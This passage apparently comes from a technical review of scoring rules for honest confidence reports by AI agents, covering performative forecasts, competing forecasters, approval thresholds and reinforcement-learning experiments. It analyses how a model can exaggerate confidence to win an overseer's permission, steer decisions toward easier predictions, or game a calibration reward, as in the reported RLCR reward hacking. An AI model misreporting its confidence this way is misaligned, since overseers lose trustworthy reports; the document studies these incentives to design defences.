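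Chan's solution is to pay a constant amount and rely on the audit alone. The reporter then gains nothing by influencing the outcome and does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor must know or be able to estimate the probability that the report was meant to supply. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a trainer can subtract the penalty from the reward, so the estimate is the harder part. The trainer can get it by running the task repeatedly from the step where the report was made, with the report hidden, but this takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

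### Forecasts for each possible response

A report often affects the outcome only through what its reader does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In their example, policymakers introduce social distancing if they expect many Covid-19 cases, and distancing prevents those cases. No single forecast is correct, because putting the chance of many cases above 50% makes them impossible, while a lower forecast makes them certain. Forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

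This restores a target that the report can't change, provided the listed responses capture the report's whole effect. The list may have to be very detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster might still influence what the professor orders at one of them by predicting that the professor won't enjoy lunch there.

Ordinary scores can still reward dishonesty when forecasts are conditional on the action taken. Suppose that one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision-maker takes the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action, the decision-maker takes the other one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.19. The false 20% forecast is never tested because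 the better action isn't taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores don't generally ensure honest forecasts in this setting, even when the target itself doesn't depend on the forecast.

They discuss several repairs:

- **Pay for results.** The forecaster receives the decision-maker's own payoff, plus a proper score too small to outweigh the difference between any two actions. This requires a measure of the payoff and a known minimum difference.
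- **Divide by the action's probability.** If the decision-maker chooses at random, dividing each score by the probability of the chosen action makes every action count equally. The decision-maker must sometimes take bad actions, and an action taken 1% of the time has its score multiplied by 100.
- **Score the error alone.** The trainer estimates the misreporting cost and ignores how unpredictable the outcome was.

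Scoring the error alone is especially promising for agents, because a trainer can often run the same task more than once. For the Brier score, the estimate needs at least two independent outcomes after the same report. With outcomes y₁ and y₂, the penalty reduces to

(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

If the true probability is p, the average penalty is (r − p)². An honest report therefore has an expected penalty of zero on every question, easy or hard. In the two-question example, the easy follow-up no longer has an advantage, and overstating adds 0.04 to the expected penalty with no benefit. When a report affects its own outcome, every self-fulfilling report has an expected penalty of zero, so the model has no incentive to choose the one with the more predictable outcome.

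This repair doesn't work for an event that happens only once, and it doubles the number of runs. The model still receives no penalty for a false forecast about an action that nobody takes, although it no longer receives a reward for one either. And if the trainer also rewards success and credits that reward to the report, the model can again increase its reward by exaggerating.

### Competition between forecasters

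Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the decision-maker towards an easier prediction, the others benefit equally, so the advantage cancels out.

In the earlier example, the two actions have success rates of 50% and 25%. If two forecasters both report 20% for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one and both forecasters get a reward of zero. If one of them instead reports the true 50%, the decision-maker, who goes by the more favourable forecast, takes the better action. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of −0.25 and its rival has −0.34, so the honest forecaster's expected reward is the difference, 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are correct. Any symmetric scoring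 rule that achieves this must be zero-sum, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

The result extends to a series of questions in which each answer affects the next question. A decision-maker can repeatedly divide the possible actions in half and ask which half is better. In equilibrium, every forecaster expects to earn zero on every question, so none has a reason to choose an answer that leads to an easier one.

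Hudson tested the idea in a simulated task with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding the model during training for influencing the decision. Without competition, the model's forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both kinds of accuracy kept rising when models competed. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the reward for influence when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

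The theory assumes all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose that in the two-question example a rival gives 50% for both follow-ups, while the model knows that the easy one has a 95% chance. The model expects to beat the rival by 0.2025 on the easy question and by nothing on the hard one, so its incentive to steer toward the easy question is as large as it was originally. Using two copies of one model reduces such differences in information. The forecasters should also report at the same time. If one can read the other's report first, the forecaster who reports first may gain by misleading the second, as happened in prediction markets.

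### Repeated retraining

A trainer can also let reports influence events without rewarding the model for that influence. The trainer publishes one version's reports, records what happens, and trains the next version to forecast those recorded outcomes. If one version reports r and the event then happens with probability f(r), the next version learns to report f(r). The outcomes are fixed within each round, so an ordinary proper score works. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this process converges to the self-fulfilling report if the influence is always below 1.

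In the bank example, suppose the AI first reports that a run is certain. The recorded frequency of runs is then 94.6%, so the next version reports 94.6%, the one after that reports about 92.6%, and the reports approach 90%. If the first report is below 60%, they approach 10% instead. The outcome therefore depends on the first report, not on which outcome is more predictable or better. Retraining can also fail to settle. In the Covid-19 example, the forecasts would swing between 0 and 1 forever.

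Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, can lead back to the best-scoring false report. Suppose the trainer publishes reports of 90% and 100% in separate copies of the bank example. The copies with the higher report see more bank runs and score better on average, so the update makes that report more likely. This happens even if each report gets credit only for its own score. To avoid it, the trainer must score all the sampled reports against the same recorded outcome, which none of them influenced.

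A later stage that selects whole models or training settings by their total scores can bring the incentive back, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training. The right incentive in training also doesn't determine how a model will reason in new situations. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that a forecaster that ignores the effects of its own forecasts would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

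## Reports that decide whether the model may proceed

In the two-question example, a confident report got the model an easier question. People who oversee AI agents often deliberately attach a larger reward to confidence by letting the agent proceed if its reported confidence is high enough and taking over if not. If the model gains from permission, its report is rewarded both for accuracy and for what it authorises. Whenever the gain from permission exceeds the accuracy reward lost by misreporting, the model does better to misreport. Even then, the overseer may be able to approve the right requests.

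### A forecaster with a stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. She will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance is low and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. When the chance of rain is near the mayor's threshold, the forecaster can get the kickback by overstating it, with very little loss of accuracy.

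Boutilier's solution is to deduct from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so that the pay and the gain add up to an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal here has this form.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an overseer who can't make the deduction. The scoring rule is already fixed, perhaps because another team trained the model, and the overseer controls only which reports win approval. Let p be the model's belief that its action will succeed, r its report, and q(r) the probability of approval after that report. With a weight b on accuracy and a value g on approval, the model under the Brier score chooses r to maximise

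g·q(r) − b(r − p)².

The overseer's break-even probability is the chance of success at which approving and refusing are equally good. It depends only on the ratio g/b, where g is the gain from a success and b is the loss from a failure. Suppose a patch that works saves an engineer two hours and one that fails wastes three. If the patch works with probability p, letting the agent proceed saves 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 hours on average, so the break-even probability is 0.6.

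### Raising the bar

It seems natural to approve every report of 0.6 or more. But if g/b is 0.04, a model will overstate its confidence by up to 0.2 to win approval, because 0.2² is 0.04. Every model with a belief above 0.4 then gets through. If the engineer raises the bar to 0.8, the same willingness to exaggerate lets through only beliefs above 0.6:

| Belief | Report with bar at 0.6 | Approved | Report with bar at 0.8 | Approved |
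|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

If the model's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lower bar saves the engineer an average of 0.30 hours per task and the higher bar saves 0.40 hours, as much as the engineer would save by reading the model's beliefs directly.

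The right bar is the report at which a model with the break-even belief would get the same expected payoff from reporting honestly as from exaggerating to win approval. A less confident model would have to exaggerate more, so it reports honestly and the engineer refuses it. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that this bar correctly separates beliefs above break-even from those below it under every strictly proper scoring rule, provided the prize is not too large. In this example, the bar under the log score would be 0.73. An engineer who used 0.8 for a model trained on the log score would wrongly refuse it when its belief was between 0.6 and about 0.68.

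The bar doesn't depend on how common each belief is, so an engineer can keep the same bar when the mix of tasks changes. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast the bar with the reserve price in an auction, which a seller sets from the distribution of bidders' valuations.

The reports themselves are still wrong. If the model's beliefs are evenly spread, a report of exactly 0.8 comes from beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8, and only 70% of those tasks succeed. This does no harm if the engineer uses the number only to approve or refuse, but it matters if someone else acts on it, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium. Averaging several models' reports doesn't correct the error when they all exaggerate in the same direction.

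### Why good decisions and honest reports conflict

Every model will report honestly only if the chance of approval does not depend on the report. An overseer who approves that way learns nothing from the reports, so any useful approval rule gives some models a reason to misreport.

Some rules distort reports in a way the overseer can undo. If the chance of approval equals the report, then under the Brier score a model with g/b = 0.04 adds 0.02 to every belief, except very close to 1. The engineer can subtract 0.02 to recover the belief. But this rule approves a model with a belief of 0.3 almost a third of the time, and it saves only about 0.16 hours per task. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that no rule in which approval changes linearly with the report can be best, if the prize is small enough for a bar to work. The best rules need a sharper change, which gives models with different beliefs the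 same best report. With the bar at 0.8, beliefs of 0.7 and 0.8 both lead to a report of 0.8, so the engineer can't recover the belief from the report.

In the example, the chance of approval can rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at a report of 0.8, instead of jumping, and the rule still sorts every model correctly. This slope, ten percentage points of approval for each percentage point of reported confidence, is the smallest that works. In general, the minimum slope under the Brier score is 2/√(g/b).

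The slope can be gentler when reviewers disagree. Suppose their bars are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and the model doesn't know which reviewer it will get. The chance of approval then rises only five percentage points for each point of reported confidence. A model with a belief between 0.6 and 0.7 exaggerates by just 0.1 and sometimes fails to win approval, while one with a belief between 0.55 and 0.6 sometimes succeeds. The loss is small, about 0.006 of the 0.40 hours. Close to the minimum slope, the smallest achievable loss shrinks with the cube of the shortfall, so where the bar is matters more than how sharp it is.

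If the trainer can change the reward, Boutilier's deduction restores honest reporting. The trainer subtracts g whenever the model wins approval, and the engineer moves the approval threshold back to 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer then gets honest reports but makes no better decisions than with the raised threshold. Training each report only on its own score has the same effect as the deduction, because the report then gets no credit for the approval.

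The deduction also limits overstatement when the trainer's estimate is slightly wrong. If the trainer estimates g/b at 0.03 when it is 0.04, a prize of 0.01 remains and models overstate by at most 0.1. Boutilier proved general limits of this kind. The incentive to misreport is strongest near the decision boundary, where a wrong decision harms the overseer least. Keeping the boundary secret reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

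### What the overseer has to know

To set the raised bar, the engineer must know g/b. The next table keeps the bar at 0.8 and varies the true ratio:

| True g/b | Lowest belief that gets through | Hours saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.375 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.175 |

Nobody sets a trained model's g the way a contract sets an employee's bonus. Once training is over, the model receives no reward, and g/b describes how strongly training has made it favour permission over accuracy, so the engineer has to infer the ratio from behaviour. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that exaggerated reports pile up at the bar. In their mathematical model, there is also an empty range of width √(g/b) just below the bar. If a bar at 0.8 produced no reports between 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio would be 0.04. Real models may not optimise this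 exactly, and many of them report only a few round numbers, which would hide the gap.

During training, g can arise without anyone intending it. If completing the task earns a reward of L and the model can't complete it without approval, approval is worth L·p to the model. This value rises with confidence, but that doesn't disrupt the sorting, so the engineer can set the bar using the value at break-even, 0.6L. The greater problem is that approval can be worth too much. Under the Brier score, a model with a belief of 0.6 loses at most 0.4²b = 0.16b by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, no bar keeps out every model with a belief below 0.6. With RLCR's equal weights on correctness and calibration, approval is worth 0.6b at break-even, nearly four times the limit. Even if the bar were 100%, any model with a belief above about 0.38 would claim it.

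Giving accuracy at least 3.75 times the weight of task completion would bring the prize within the limit. But a single total reward avoids favouring deliberate failure only if the Brier weights add up to no more than L, so the two requirements conflict. The log score always allows a bar, here at about 0.96, because claiming certainty carries an unlimited expected penalty. However, combining it with a completion reward can also favour deliberate failure. Crediting reports and actions separately avoids the conflict.

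If the prize is fixed and too large, the overseer can reduce it by approving only some of the models that claim certainty. With g/b = 0.25, approving 64% of them cuts the effective prize to 0.16, and only models with beliefs above 0.6 apply. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that this is the best rule among those that refuse every model below break-even. That restriction can reduce the time saved. In the example, the rule saves 0.256 hours per task, while approving every claim of certainty saves 0.375, even though it admits models with beliefs as low as 0.5. At g/b = 1, every model would claim certainty, and approving them all would lose the engineer half an hour per task, while approving 16% would save 0.064 hours.

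The model covers a single request, but an agent may need permission many times in one episode. Suppose the first approval is worth 0.04 and brings a 50% chance of a second worth the same amount. The first approval is then worth 0.06 in total, and the bar must rise to about 0.845 if the break-even probability stays at 0.6. If one approval covers five stages worth 0.04 each, it is worth 0.20, and no bar works under the Brier score. The right bar therefore depends on how much of the episode remains and on what the agent expects to learn.

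When the interaction repeats, the overseer can also catch exaggeration and withdraw permission, which lowers the value of approval. Detection can be slow, because the number of outcomes needed scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration. An average overstatement of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 outcomes to detect, and one of 0.02 takes about 2,500. Lovén and Tarkoma leave the repeated case open.

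### When refusal hides the outcome

The raised bar depends on the model receiving a score even after a refusal. A weather forecast can be scored either way, since it rains or stays dry wherever the mayor holds the ceremony. But if the engineer discards a patch, we may never learn whether it would have worked.

If refused requests are not scored, the model can do better by reporting a low number and accepting the refusal. At a belief of 0.8, for example, an honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.16, while approval is worth only 0.04 (both in units of b). The model would seek approval only when its belief was above about 0.96, although the engineer would benefit from approving every request with a belief above 0.6.

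Economists met the same difficulty in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser then chooses one. Hanson proposed running a separate market for each action and cancelling all trades on the actions not taken. Othman and Sandholm showed that honest forecasting is no longer optimal under this design if the organiser simply follows the forecasts.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader reports this, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the trader also claims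 that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast (with the Brier score summed over both outcomes).

### What randomising costs

One repair from the previous section was to choose the action at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues proved that this restores the incentive for honest forecasts as long as every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. They also proved that a decision market needs this randomness. Two traders who disagree only about an action that the organiser will never take expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them prefer to report their own belief. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but only for rare forecasts.

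An engineer deciding whether to let an agent proceed needs outcomes only for requests that go ahead, so it is enough to let some low reports through at random. With evenly spread beliefs and correct sorting otherwise, the costs are:

| Share of low reports let through | Hours saved per task | Weight on their scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | No scores |
| 1% | 0.391 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.355 | 20 |
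| 20% | 0.220 | 5 |

Letting through 1% wastes little of the engineer's time on average, but it makes the scores very noisy. For an honest report of 0.1, the standard deviation of the score rises from 0.24 to about 2.6. A trainer would need more than a hundred times as many episodes to measure the average score as precisely. Letting through a larger share reduces the noise but wastes more of the engineer's time.

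Letting some low reports through at random supplies the missing scores, but the model still gains from approval, so the engineer still needs the raised threshold. The threshold can be slightly lower than before, because a low report now has some chance of success. Letting 5% of low reports through lowers it from 0.80 to about 0.795.

The engineer must also be willing to carry out the random choice. A patch with a 10% chance of working loses the engineer 2.5 hours on average, so once the report arrives, the engineer would rather discard the patch. Chen and colleagues note that a commitment to follow the random choice may not be credible. A training program can enforce it automatically, but no sensible overseer would approve even 1% of low-confidence requests to delete a production database.

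Randomisation also guarantees honesty only from a forecaster who considers just the current report. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that traders in a properly randomised decision market have the same expected payoffs as in separate prediction markets, one for each action. Traders therefore still have the same reasons to wait or bluff as in prediction markets.

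*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the decision is. A coding agent could forecast whether its patch will pass a hidden set of tests, which the engineer runs even on patches that will never be used. The engineer can then score every report without approving bad patches. The forecast is only as useful as the tests, since a patch that passes them may still fail in use.

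Competing forecasters also make randomising unnecessary, but their forecasts for the actions not taken may still be wrong. Hudson considers a rule under which the decision-maker takes an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This tests those forecasts, but a little noise in the forecasts could lead the decision-maker to take a bad action.

### Asking for a recommendation

If the engineer only needs to know whether to proceed, the model can recommend an action and receive a share of the benefit as its reward. Chen and colleagues show that this works without randomising the decision if the decision-maker wants the highest expected value. But a fixed share doesn't reward the model for reporting how large the benefit is likely to be.

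Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, add that incentive by selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project at rising prices. In the patch example, let y be the hours saved, which is 2 after a success, −3 after a failure and 0 if the engineer takes over. The model recommends an action and reports its expected saving, m, which can't be negative. Its reward is

m·y − m²/2.

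In effect, the model buys m shares that each pay y, for a total price of m²/2. At a belief of 0.8, proceeding saves an expected one hour, so the model maximizes its expected reward, at 0.5, by recommending that it proceed and reporting m = 1. Exaggerating to m = 2 would reduce its expected reward to zero. At a belief of 0.5, proceeding would lose half an hour on average, so the model recommends that the engineer take over and buys no shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out negative holdings because an expert who profits when the project goes badly has a reason to recommend a bad action.

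Such a rule can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about the expected value of the recommended action's outcome. If the expert were also rewarded for forecasting other features of the outcome, it could gain by recommending a worse action whose results were easier to predict. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected value is enough to determine the recommended action's chance of success, so an expected saving of one hour implies an 80% chance.

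When a patch has a third possible outcome, important information may not reach the engineer. Suppose a patch might also open a security hole, losing the engineer 48 hours. A patch with an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of an ordinary failure has the same expected saving, one hour, as a patch with a 98% chance of working and a 2% chance of a security hole. The model has no incentive to tell the engineer which kind it has written. It also gives no probability when it recommends that the engineer take over, so the engineer can't tell a nearly adequate patch from a hopeless one.

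The guarantee assumes that the model's only stake in the decision is its shares. If the model also gains from being allowed to proceed, it will recommend proceeding too often. The engineer can correct for this by requiring a minimum share purchase, but setting the right minimum again depends on knowing how large that gain is.

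## Experiments that train confidence in multi-step tasks

A model can gain from misreporting only if its reports affect something besides their own scores. Few experiments have trained models to report confidence during multi-step tasks, and nearly all were designed to rule out such effects. They therefore test how well scoring rules work when most of the theory's premises hold. Even then, the trained reports often differ from those that would maximise expected reward.

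### Scoring every step against the final result

Hathidara ran the most direct experiment. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step, it writes an action and then a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. In the basic version, a report c earns

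r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1·4c(1 − c) + 0.2e,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and e is 1 if the report is readable. The middle term, called the spread term, keeps reports away from 0 and 1. The training algorithm is a form of GRPO that makes six attempts at each task. The advantage of each step is

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Ȳ is the group's success rate and r̄ is the group's average step reward. This formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the overconfidence that the division causes.

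At each step, the agent writes its action before its confidence, and the history it reads at later steps leaves out its past confidence reports. A confidence report therefore can't affect the action at that step or anything that follows.

Hathidara first trained the model offline, on recorded attempts by the untrained agent. The model wrote an action and a confidence report for each recorded step, and its reward was based on comparing the report with the outcome of the attempt. On new recordings, AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop.

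Some of this gain came from the model learning to give readable reports. The untrained model often left the report out, and the program counted a missing report as 50%. On readable reports alone, the untrained model's AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld.

A step's position also helps predict whether an attempt will fail, because failed attempts tend to run longer. A predictor using only the step number and the output length reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the three environments. After Hathidara removed what those two features predict, the trained model's confidence reports still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained model's were near chance. So the model learned something beyond step number and output length.

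### Results with a live agent

In the main experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld. Hathidara compared four calibration rewards with a control that rewarded success and the readability of reports but not their accuracy. Two of the rewards used the spread term. The other two replaced it with a dispersion term, which rewards reports that differ from the group's average report. One reward of each kind also reweighted the Brier score so that successes and failures counted equally within a group.

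| Reward | Average report, all steps | ECE, all steps | Average report, first 3 steps | ECE, first 3 steps | AUROC, first 3 steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.477 | 0.277 | 0.689 | 20.1% |
| Control | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.476 | 0.290 | 0.708 | 18.8% |
| Brier, spread | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Reweighted Brier, spread | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.054 | 0.765 | 19.7% |
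| Brier, dispersion | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.790 | 18.9% |
| Reweighted Brier, dispersion | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.737 | 20.3% |

All four rewards lowered ECE and raised early AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101. The control's gain of 0.019 was within the noise. Success rates hardly changed, so there is no sign that the agent learned to fail on purpose. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But Hathidara trained each version only once, so the differences between the four rewards may be partly due to chance.

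Much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because successes end early and failures can run for 30 steps. An agent that always reported 5.7% would have an ECE near zero.

The Brier score confirms that little else changed over the whole episode. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, depending on the version of the agent. Always reporting that rate as the confidence would score between −0.054 and −0.044, and the trained agents scored in the same range. In the first three steps, they scored between −0.157 and −0.137, slightly better than the roughly −0.16 to −0.15 that a constant report would score.

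### Which tasks, but not which attempts

An engineer might use an agent's early confidence to decide which tasks to give it or which of its attempts to stop. Hathidara separated these uses by computing AUROC in two ways. The between-task version gives every step the average confidence for its task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.

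Over the first three steps, between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although the gain was clear for only one of the four rewards. Within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. None of the rewards met Hathidara's preset criterion for within-task improvement. The evidence is weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

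The clearest change was that the agent recognised hard tasks sooner. In one test where it always chose its most probable output, the untrained agent reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. With random sampling, AUROC at the first step was 0.562 before training and 0.642 to 0.700 afterwards. But the untrained agent already ranked tasks well after a few steps. When an engineer used average early confidence to pick half of the tasks, the success rate on those tasks was 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

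All attempts at a task start from the same text, so at the first step they differ only in the first action. Unless that action matters a great deal, the correct confidence is almost the same for every attempt, and even a model that reported it would have a within-task AUROC close to 0.5. By the third step the model has more evidence, so a lack of improvement there is more informative.

In TextWorld, Hathidara found a within-task gain of 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps. The trained agent also gave slightly more readable reports, and the control experiment couldn't show whether that or the calibration reward caused the gain. In live WebShop runs, the agent solved too few tasks for a comparison. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which is within the noise.

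### What the reward actually asks for

The Brier score is proper, but the spread term isn't, so their sum doesn't favour honest reports. The calculations here are original and unpublished. If the true chance of success is p, a report c earns on average

−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c),

plus terms that don't depend on c. Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4.

An agent certain to fail should report 14%, and one certain to succeed should report 86%. Because the formula is linear, the average of the best reports depends only on the average of p. With 5.7% of steps in successful attempts, the predicted average report is 0.184 and the predicted ECE is about 0.127, provided nearly all reports are below one half. The agent's actual average report was 0.161, and its ECE was 0.115. Under a pure Brier reward, the best reports would average 0.057 and the ECE would be zero, so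 the spread term can account for most of the remaining calibration error.

The formula does worse in the first three steps, where it predicts an average report of 0.286 and the agent averaged 0.189. This may be because the agent didn't learn to distinguish early steps from late ones well enough. If it had to give the same report at every step, the best choice would be 0.184, which is close to its average in both windows. This comparison is rough because Hathidara trained the agent on tasks chosen for their mixed outcomes, which probably had a different success rate from the test tasks.

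The dispersion term changes the best report differently. If m is the group's average report, the best report satisfies

c − m = (p − m) / 0.6,

so it exaggerates every difference from the average by two thirds. This doesn't pull reports towards the middle, and it leaves the average close to the true rate except where a report would have to be negative. The agents trained with this term did report much lower averages than those trained with the spread term, about 0.08 compared with 0.16. Their early reports, however, were too low, when the formula implies they should have been too high.

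Reweighting the Brier score changes the meaning of the report. In a group with success rate s, the reward multiplies the Brier score by 0.5/s for successes and by 0.5/(1 − s) for failures. Without the spread term, and treating s as the task's true success rate, the best report satisfies

c / (1 − c) = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)].

This compares the attempt's odds of success with the usual odds for that task. Before the attempt begins, p equals s, so the best report is 50% whether the task is easy or hard.

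In practice, a group of six attempts often contains no successes, and the reward then pushes reports down. Allowing for such groups and the spread term, the highest-scoring first report is about 0.45 for a task with a 20% success rate, and 0.22 even for a task that the agent never solves. The agent's reports averaged only 0.183 over the first three steps, almost the same as with the ordinary Brier score. The agent therefore hadn't learned the highest-scoring reports, so this version's low early ECE isn't evidence that the reward is sound.

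### Why improper scores ranked as well

Hathidara also compared six calibration rewards offline in WebShop. AUROC was 0.882 with the spherical score, 0.864 with the Brier score and 0.828 with the log score, all proper scoring rules. It was 0.839 with absolute error, which is improper, and between 0.820 and 0.845 with the other two rewards. With no calibration reward, it was 0.559.

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4 gives the same AUROC as reporting p. Comparing proper and improper scores therefore requires a measure that depends on the reported values themselves, such as the Brier score.

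In theory, absolute error should still do worse, because its best report is always 0 or 1, and two values can't rank the cases within each group. But training may stop before the reports reach those extremes. Until then, the average incentive to raise a report is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success, so training pushes reports up more, or down less, when success is more likely. The test was also small, with about 220 steps, and two runs with the Brier score differed by 0.04.

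The training algorithm made a larger difference. With a reward for ranking plus the spread term, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs. A similar method called RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, reached 0.801 and 0.876. The spread term seems to harm ranking under GRPO. In another set of runs, AUROC was about 0.75 without it, 0.675 at a weight of 0.1, and lower still at larger weights.

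### One report after many steps

*The Confidence Dichotomy* trains agents that use tools over several steps but report their confidence only once, with the final answer. The episode ends there, so the report can't affect later inputs. Training assigns the combined reward to the whole episode.

The paper first shows that the effect of tool use on confidence depends on the tool. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.879 without tools and 0.948 after reinforcement learning with a search engine. On MATH-500, the average fell from 0.971 to 0.890 after reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. Both comparisons use only questions that the model got wrong in every setting. A likely reason for the difference is that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

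The paper then adds confidence rewards to the training of the search agents. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions were:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| With Brier (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| With one third of the Brier weight | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

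RLCR gave excellent calibration but halved the accuracy, which the paper calls reward hacking. The published figures are exactly what would result if the agent reported only 0 or 1 and every answer with a confidence of 0 was wrong. On Natural Questions, the agent would have claimed certainty on 31.4% of the questions, being right on 22.3% and wrong on 9.1%. This gives the published ECE of 0.091 and the published AUROC of 1 − ½ × (9.1/77.7) = 0.941. The same calculation gives the published AUROC on the other two question sets, 0.902 and 0.983. On the remaining 69% or so of Natural Questions, the agent would have given a wrong answer and correctly reported that it was wrong.

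RLCR's guarantee against deliberate failure assumes that the model can report any confidence from 0 to 1. A model that reports only 0 or 1 should choose 0 whenever its chance of being right is below one half, and at that confidence RLCR gives a right answer no more reward than a wrong one. The agents were trained with GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation may have pushed their reports to the extremes. If the Brier term's weight is cut to a third, a correct answer at a confidence of 0 still receives a reward of 2/3, so the model still has an incentive to find it.

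The margin-separated reward pays 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer with confidence q and −β₂q² for a wrong one. If both constants equal β, this is the same as

(1 + β)·y − β(q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR with a Brier weight of β/(1 + β) relative to correctness, which is always below 1. If the constants differ, the reward is no longer proper. For example, if β₁ is twice β₂, the best report at a 50% chance of being right is 67%.

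RLCR caused fewer problems in larger models on some questions. With RLCR, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.2% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 61.1% with a correctness-only reward. But its accuracy dropped from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions it wasn't trained on. No reward brought ECE on Natural Questions below 0.2 while keeping accuracy high.

### Confidence during the reasoning

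*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence at several points within one chain of reasoning. At each point, a program stops the model, makes it answer several times and records the share of correct answers. A probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state, learns to predict that share. The model's reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus 0.1 times a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the answers were correct, minus its average at the other points.

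The margin reward trains only the reasoning, and encourages reasoning that makes good and bad points easier for the probe to distinguish. The probe itself learns from a log loss, so its calibration still comes from a proper score. The margin would be improper as a reward for stated confidence, because it grows in proportion to the gap, and a reporter would do best by giving 1 at every good point and 0 at every bad one.

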